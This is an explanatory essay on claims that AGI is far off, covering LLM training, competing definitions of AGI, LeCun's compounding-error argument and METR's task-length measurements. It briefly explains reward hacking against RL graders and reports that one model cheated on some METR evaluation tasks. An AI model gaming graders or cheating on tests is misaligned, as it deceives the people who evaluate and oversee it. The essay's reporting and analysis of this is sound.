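# Claims that AGI is far off, and the view that human-level economic performance is enough

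## How current AI models are trained, and the claims in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system as broadly capable as a person. Some researchers say there is no credible path from today's methods to AGI, however much computing power companies add. Other people, mostly in business, reply that AGI may have no usable definition, and that an AI able to match people at paid work would be enough. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models on office tasks in simulated workplaces, and whether that makes sense depends partly on what they are trying to build.

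### From predicting text to doing tasks

Nearly all of the argument concerns one kind of system, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network on the extended text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on LLMs.

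Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and other data, compares its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, estimates that a typical training run uses about 20 trillion tokens. He says 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, according to 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report. Besides web data, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists data from partner companies and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Training also takes a great deal of computing power. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips in the training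 run for its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Office workers use pivot tables to group and summarize spreadsheet rows, for example to turn ten thousand sales records into a small table of revenue by region. The pretraining data contain many tutorials on pivot tables, and a pretrained model can continue one fluently. But it has never had to make a pivot table from somebody's messy file and get the right numbers.

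Mid-training brings the model closer to that. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training refers to the later and usually much smaller stages that fit a model to its intended uses. Mid-training data are more specialized than pretraining data, with more code, mathematics and examples of instructions with responses, though developers also mix in general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as strengthening chosen abilities, such as coding, reasoning and handling long documents, while keeping the general ones. For the pivot table, mid-training data might include worked examples, each containing a request, a file and the sequence of commands that fulfilled the request. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on text that developers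 chose because it shows the wanted skill.

The term "mid-training" has no agreed definition. It first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is one of the best-known statements of doubt about the present approach, uses the term to cover practice in simulated software as well. Most researchers would place that in the next stage, reinforcement learning.

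In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers used RL on language models before the current boom, relying on human ratings to make chatbots more helpful. Beginning with OpenAI's o1 model, they applied it to mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, a method researchers call RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define the parts of RLVR in plain terms and include a pivot table among their examples.

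The task is a prompt, such as "Create a pivot table showing revenue by region from this dataset," together with a way of telling whether the model has done what the prompt asked. The RL environment consists of the actions the model can take and everything that determines their effects. For the pivot table, the environment is a clone of Excel with the dataset loaded, in which the model can select cells, open menus and enter formulas. The grader is the program that scores the result, here by comparing the finished table with a reference solution. For other tasks, the grader may run software tests, or it may be a second language model with a list of criteria.

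In rough outline, the model then tries the task many times, say 64. Because it chooses its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. In some it picks the wrong column, in others it counts the sales instead of adding them up, and in a few it gets the table right. The grader scores all 64, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the choices that led to good attempts more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. The earlier stages matter so much partly because they have to bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds by itself.

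Laboratories also save successful attempts from RL and use them as worked examples in mid-training, so a pivot table that one model built by trial and error can become text that another model learns to imitate.

What a model learns depends on the grader. If the grader checks only the totals, a model that works out the sums elsewhere and types them into the cells will score as well as one that builds a real pivot table, and training will reinforce the shortcut. People in the field call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of a good environment. Some work is also much easier to grade than other work. Revenue by region is either right or wrong, but two programs can pass the same tests even when one is much better designed.

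Mathematics and code came first because they are easy to check. Demand has since grown for enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, making slides from a brief or updating customer records. Startups now sell the laboratories clones of commercial software, and one Excel clone can support hundreds of tasks.

A model trained this way can work as an agent, which is a model connected to tools and running in a loop. It reads the state of a file or screen, issues a command, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the job done. The tools may be a web browser, a code editor or a whole desktop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for business customers, describes a model that works through the same applications people use, including those with no special interface for software. If a user asks for revenue by region, such an agent can find the file, build the table, check the totals and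 put the result into a report.

Practice in the simulated Excel changed the model's weights, but doing the job for the customer ordinarily does not. If a user explains on Monday that "North" and "Northern" are the same region, the agent can save a note and reread it on Tuesday, but its weights will be the same. Lasting improvement from experience after deployment is called continual learning. Much of the dispute comes from disagreement over whether models need it and how soon they might get it.

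### Three separate claims

People who say that AGI is far off, and people who say that it hardly matters, often run together three propositions:

- The no-path claim: current methods, however far companies scale them, will not produce AGI.
- The distance claim: AGI is many years away.
- The economic view: human-level performance on paid tasks is the goal that matters, whether or not it counts as AGI.

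LeCun holds the no-path claim. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, a startup building "world models", which are meant to predict what happens in the physical world. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In Seoul in October he granted that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argued that most of the real world is much less predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He made a narrower claim in an interview that 杨 covered in late November, saying that training on text alone will never reach human-level AI. A defender of current methods could accept that, because models now also learn from images and from practice in simulated software, but would have to reject the Paris statement, which was about LLMs in general.

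Patel holds that AGI is far off. Writing in December 2025, he expected "actual AGI" within "the next decade or two", and thought that human-level continual learning alone might take another five to ten years. Those dates are distant only compared with the forecasts he was answering, which put transformative AI a few years away, and Patel himself finds them astonishing. He defines AGI very strongly, as billions of humanlike minds on servers, able to copy themselves and pool what they learn.

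The economic view is harder to attribute to a named person, because those who hold it tend to show it in what they build. OpenAI comes closest, since its charter sets as the company's goal "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). But OpenAI calls such systems AGI, while the economic view in its pure form does not need the term. The founder of one RL environment company described the same priority to Barber and Denain without mentioning AGI, saying that laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and what they can measure.

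None of the three propositions entails another. Even if current methods will not produce AGI, it is many years away only if the missing method will take a long time to find. LeCun's company is trying to find it. Patel reports that people who expect an AI takeoff within five years also dispute that the search must be long. They say that the present style of RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, millions of copies of which can then work out how to make machines learn from experience. Patel finds this very implausible, but it is consistent. Conversely, someone could believe that current methods will produce AGI and still expect a long wait, because chips, power stations and good training tasks take time to build.

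Unlike the other two claims, the economic view concerns what is worth aiming at, so it is compatible with any forecast. According to Axios, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. That belief implies that both the no-path claim and the distance claim are false. The table shows four of the possible combinations.

| Who | No-path claim | Distance claim | Economic view |
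|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who expects a new method to bring AGI soon, and cares about AGI for its own sake | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| A forecaster who trusts current methods but expects decades of building, and cares about AGI for its own sake | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Brockman, if he also holds to OpenAI's charter | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| An executive who thinks AGI remote and wants dependable office work from AI now | accepts | accepts | accepts |

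The executive's position is coherent, since a person can think both that AGI is distant and that the spending on RL is sound, but this does not show that the position is true. Patel argues that most jobs consist of small tasks that differ between companies and from day to day, and that no set of skills built in beforehand can automate even one job. If he is right, an AI that matched people at paid work would need much of the learning ability that AGI needs, and the executive's goal would be about as far off as the researcher's.

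### What the models can do in December 2026

AI models have advanced so much since 2024 that the chatbots of that year are a poor basis for judging these claims. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model had carried out a change across the payments company Stripe's 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. In September OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and showed it filling in a tax return and laying out a circuit board. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher on a test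 of multistep professional tasks at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the newer model as "a new standard for professional work". An independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), places it second to Fable 5.2.

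Paid work as a whole is harder for AI models than mathematics. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, up from 17.9 percent for the previous version but still less than half. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early users of GPT-6.2 also complained of agents that got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing the task, though OpenAI believes some of these users had missed last-minute improvements.

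## What artificial general intelligence means, and whether it can be defined

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an AGI depends on what the term means, and people define it differently. Researchers have mostly proposed capability definitions, which are based on what a system can do or learn. Economic definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, are based on the work a system replaces or the money it makes. Four capability definitions are exact enough to apply to particular cases.

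### Four capability definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure the intelligence of any agent at all, whether a person, an animal or a machine. Informally, they take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- Υ(π), on the left, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is a rule that takes everything it has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
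- μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job. After each action it returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
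- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.

An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attention to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. A different weighting could rank the same agents differently. Also, no program can compute K in general, so nobody can work out an exact score.

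The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he ties intelligence to a chosen range of tasks and separates it from skill. With enough practice or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system excellent at one task and useless at everything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced and how far the tasks depart from the practice. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

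$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Here T is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value placed on solving it. C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, and P is the probability of that course. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution goes beyond what the practice and the system's starting state supply. Priors measure how much of the solution the developer built in, and experience measures how much relevant new information the system received during practice. Other things equal, a system that needs twice as much information to reach the same skill scores half as high. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, accepts that efficient learning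 is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole of such a broad notion reduces to it.

Both formulas measure intelligence by degree, and neither contains a threshold for AGI. Legg, by then at Google DeepMind, later worked on a scheme that does. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems on generality and performance. Narrow systems handle one clearly defined kind of task, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance starts at Level 0, "No AI". Emerging systems (Level 1) match or slightly beat an unskilled person. Competent systems (Level 2) reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert systems (Level 3) the 90th and Virtuoso systems (Level 4) the 99th, while Superhuman systems (Level 5) outperform everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks.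 The rating does not depend on how the system works inside, whether it is conscious or whether anyone has put it to use.

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and rated no system higher. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality also comes in degrees and propose five levels of it. A more practical problem is that Morris and colleagues did not provide a test with their scheme, leaving open which tasks one should include and what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up by Google researchers, proposes a list of mental abilities to measure but still reports a lack of empirical grounding.

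In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they offer tests for it. The tests cover ten abilities adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from about a century of results on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

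| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the tests are easy for an educated adult. To check memory storage, a tester might ask the system about a film they discussed last weekend. Four of the ten points for retrieval depend on not making things up, for example when someone asks about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one possible choice. They warn against relying on the total because a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to retain anything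 new. They also stress that they are measuring human-level AI and not "economy-level AI", so a high score does not directly predict how much work a system could automate.

### A calculator, a person without language, and Astra

A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that some people with brain damage can no longer understand or speak words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. These cases, together with Astra, are a useful test of the definitions.

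| Definition | Calculator | Person without language | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | near zero | high | well above any narrow system, but no exact score is possible |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | near zero | high | uncertain, because its skill rests on enormous experience |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Level 0, narrow | unclear | at least Emerging AGI, arguably Competent |
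| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 3 percent at most | 83 percent at most | no published score; 90 percent at most if saved notes do not count as memory |

The calculator is an easy case to judge. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It earns a lot of reward at chess but very little elsewhere, so they rank it below a trivial program that only keeps statistics on which actions brought reward. Chollet would say the calculator has skill but no intelligence, because it never learns. Morris and colleagues use calculator software as their example of a narrow system at Level 0. On the ten abilities, the calculator could earn two points for arithmetic and one for doing sums quickly.

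The person without language is a harder case. Only some of Legg and Hutter's environments require language, and Chollet thinks a fair test of intelligence should not involve it. But the person would lose all ten points for reading and writing, four for recognizing speech and three for speaking, even if a tester put every other question in pictures. It is unclear whether the person would qualify under Morris and colleagues' levels. They say a critic can deny a system a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, and reading is such a task. But they also expect that a general system may fail some tasks, as individual people do.

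A person who plainly has general intelligence can fall short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because the standard they set for machines is an adult who has mastered everything on their list. Many healthy people would miss that standard too. A score below 100 therefore cannot, by itself, show that a system lacks general intelligence.

How Astra rates depends heavily on the definition used. Chollet's formula puts the amount of training in the denominator, and Astra's is enormous, so high scores on familiar kinds of tasks count for little. A better measure under his definition is how quickly Astra learns unfamiliar tasks, which Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to test. On the levels, Astra is far beyond the ChatGPT of 2023. It solves research-level mathematics problems and works in ordinary office software. There is no agreed benchmark for "most cognitive tasks", but calling Astra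 Competent AGI is now defensible.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model later than GPT-5 on the ten abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) was still using their figures in November. Astra's result would depend partly on whether saved notes count as memory. An agent that saves notes can say next week which film it discussed with a user, which is what the test asks. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and database searches as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. Someone who cares only about what a system can do may reply that a workaround that succeeds is an ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough.

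### Three reasons for saying that nobody can define AGI

AGI has many definitions. People who say it has none may mean that the term is vague, that experts disagree about its meaning, or that there is no such thing as general intelligence to define. These objections need different replies.

The term "AGI" is certainly vague, because no fact settles whether its borderline cases count. The usual reply is that most useful words are vague but still have clear cases. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but a 40-year-old is clearly an adult and a toddler is not. Similarly, a calculator is not AGI, while a system that could learn any desk job as quickly as a person, and keep what it learned, would be AGI under any of the four definitions. This reply seems right about the term, but it does not help classify Astra, which may well be a borderline case.

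Experts can disagree about what AGI means even when each has a precise definition in mind. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, goes back to 1997, when Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Morris and colleagues compare nine proposals. One, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, includes cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which would require a robot, whereas Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions into families and shows that whether a given system counts as AGI can depend on the definition.

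This gives people a reason to name the definition they are using, but it does not make AGI undefinable, any more than two legal ages of adulthood make adulthood undefinable. METR, for its own purposes, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that last months. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to things that others call AGI, such as "Replacement AI" for systems that make human labor obsolete. Their paper also suggests that the disagreement can shrink, since it has more than 30 authors, including Marcus, and, like METR's definition, leaves out physical skills.

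Some disagreement will remain, because choosing the tasks means deciding what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) includes the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues among the definitions that start with seemingly neutral goals, such as giving researchers a common language. But Morris and colleagues want tests built from tasks that people value, so someone has to decide whose values count and which tasks to include.

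LeCun makes the most radical complaint, that the G in AGI is nonsense because human intelligence is itself specialized and so cannot serve as an example of general intelligence. Chollet had already worked out a version of this argument by comparing minds with bodies. Human bodies evolved for the savanna, yet people can swim across lakes and climb Everest, though they cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are very bad at finding the longest route and can hardly cope with four-dimensional shapes. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks, and that it is unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense.

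If that is right, it rules out one meaning of "general". Legg and Hutter would not accept even that, since their formula covers every environment that a computer could describe and does not favor human abilities. But most people who argue about AGI mean a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has, and Chollet thinks researchers may be able to build one by extending a system's range until it matches a person's. A critic who finds "general" misleading can say "human-level" instead without changing the dispute about when such a system will arrive.

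### What follows for the claim that AGI is far off

Skeptics sometimes argue against the AI companies both that AGI means nothing and that it is decades away. These arguments are inconsistent, because if the term has no meaning, then neither "AGI is far off" nor "AGI is here" means anything.

Vagueness alone is a smaller problem for claims that AGI is far off. A three-year-old is many years from adulthood wherever we draw the line, because the distance is large compared with the range of disputed ages. A forecaster could once have said that language models were far from AGI wherever that line was drawn. That is much harder to say in December 2026, when Astra falls short of some definitions and arguably meets others. Anyone who claims AGI is far off now needs to define it. Patel does, since he means billions of humanlike minds that pool what they learn. It is quite possible that Competent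 AGI is already here and Patel's AGI is ten or twenty years away.

LeCun's position is also consistent, as long as he states it without the word "general." He mostly does, saying that language models will not lead to "real intelligence" or reach human level. Naming the missing ability would be safer still. "Current methods will not produce a system that keeps learning on the job" is a no-path claim that people can test without agreeing about AGI.

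### The declarations of September 2026

The people who announced AGI in September 2026 were less careful. On an earnings call in late August, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Days before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term". These quotations come from a personal blog, Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, so they deserve some caution, but they are consistent with his August 2025 remark that AGI was "not a super useful term", which Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* recounts.

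At the September 3 press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, granted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026) relays this account in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI did not officially call Astra an AGI.

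Three days later, Huang declared in a post that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were coming. It was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. TechSpot remarks that both times he sounded like he was trying to sell chips.

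None of this is much evidence about Astra. Brockman described a feeling and cited no test that the model had passed. Huang's August standard, being superhuman at certain tasks, does not require generality, since a calculator also meets it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a better argument in a 2023 essay, which held that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in September 2026 that generality and level of intelligence are independent, since calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He thinks language is special because predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Some people who have lost language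 can still reason, which shows that the two abilities are separate in human minds, but he replies that language models have no clean separation between them.

If generality is all that AGI requires, AGI already existed three years before Brockman announced it. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but add that a system must also perform well. A model that attempts mathematics but is often wrong is not yet able to do mathematics. This was a strong objection to the models of 2023, which they rated Emerging AGI for this reason, but it is weaker now.

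Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that even today's models are not AGI. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use huge amounts of computing power on a simple query. He says it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's view, and better test scores would not resolve the objection. But Bach's standard requires more than human efficiency, so a system could fail it and still be as broadly capable as a person. Ben Goertzel, of the SingularityNET Foundation, has used Astra and says that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is an expert, however, and the usual standard is an ordinary or well-educated adult, so a machine that could do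 everything he can and nothing more would meet many definitions of AGI.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the term stays vague because its definitions vary to suit the finances of the people trying to build it. They say it evokes awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it, and that this helps executives raise billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. They connect the term with the Stargate data center project and with a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed. They think anyone who hears a promise about AGI should ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

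Huang's post fits this account very well, but other executives fit it less well. Gizmodo lists several who backed away from the term while their companies kept spending heavily on AI, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who called it marketing "hypnosis", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said he had "always disliked" it. Gizmodo suspects they dropped it because language models cannot reach AGI. That may be right, but if using the term and dropping it are both signs of self-interest, self-interest explains little about how executives treat the term.

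Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. This is a poor description of a model that can work through a tax return in ordinary software, but their point about motives does not depend on that description. A seller's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, and checking it requires a definition the seller did not choose.

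## Arguments that language models have built-in limits

The no-path claim needs an argument that would still hold after companies had added more data, computing power and training tasks. A list of mistakes that today's models make is not enough, because the next model may not make them. LeCun's best-known argument for a lasting limit is a short calculation about errors.

### Compounding errors

The calculation follows a language model's answer token by token. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls e the probability that a given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

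$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This probability shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun's slide concludes that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called them doomed at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

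The formula holds only if every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and a model cannot recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The premise about recovery matters most. An early reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* was that a model reasoning at length can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Suppose a model catches and repairs a share r of its errors. The probability of success over n steps becomes:

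$$P(\text{correct}) = \left(1 - e(1-r)\right)^n$$

| Steps (e = 0.01) | No repair | 95% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% | 90% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 0.7% | 37% |

Success still decays exponentially with task length, so the model will eventually fail if the task is long enough. But the length at which it succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by e(1−r), or 69 steps without repair and nearly 1,400 with 95 percent repair. If developers halve the rate of unrepaired errors, the model can handle tasks twice as long. LeCun's formula therefore sets a limit for a model whose error rate never improves, but does not show how far developers can lower that rate. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It accepts the algebra but questions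 whether errors in real systems are independent and beyond repair, especially when a program checks the work.

Some tokens are also more likely to be wrong than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. Grammar and the surrounding words nearly determine the rest. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carry a 1 percent risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is correct about 40 percent of the time, even if the model never repairs a mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, which would make accuracy fall even more slowly as answers get longer. They acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings and that nobody has yet measured all its parts on a single benchmark.

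Errors are not independent, and one mistake can make later ones more likely because the model continues from text that contains it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyzes this effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with one right answer at each step. Beyond a certain length, accuracy dropped sharply, faster than LeCun's formula predicts. So his formula can be too optimistic for an unaided model doing repetitive work. An agent with a code editor can avoid much of that work by writing a short program to do it.

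### METR's measurements of task length

METR has the best-known data on whether language models fail at long tasks. Its evaluators give agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each one takes a human expert. They fit a curve relating task length to the agent's probability of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take, and an agent usually finishes much faster.

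If errors compounded at a fixed rate, this horizon would stay constant, but it has grown exponentially. In November 2026 METR published an update whose title describes these capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Under the formula, this means that the rate of unrepaired errors per hour of human work has been halving about that often.

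The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks it then used took humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human times for them are estimates.

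Statisticians have found other weaknesses in the time horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those estimates could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. These findings don't support the claim that models have a fixed error rate, because the horizons still grew, even if some of that growth was easier than it looked.

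A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for most work. If errors arrived at a constant rate, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80 percent and only 35 minutes at 99 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require a great many very short tasks. LeCun's arithmetic is a useful warning about reliability here, because a model that can often finish a week's work can still be unsafe to leave unsupervised for a morning.

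But random errors at each step do not explain METR's results very well. If they did, a model would succeed about half the time on every task near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, success depended more on whether GPT-5 could do that particular task than on how many steps it took.

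The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to project a trend.

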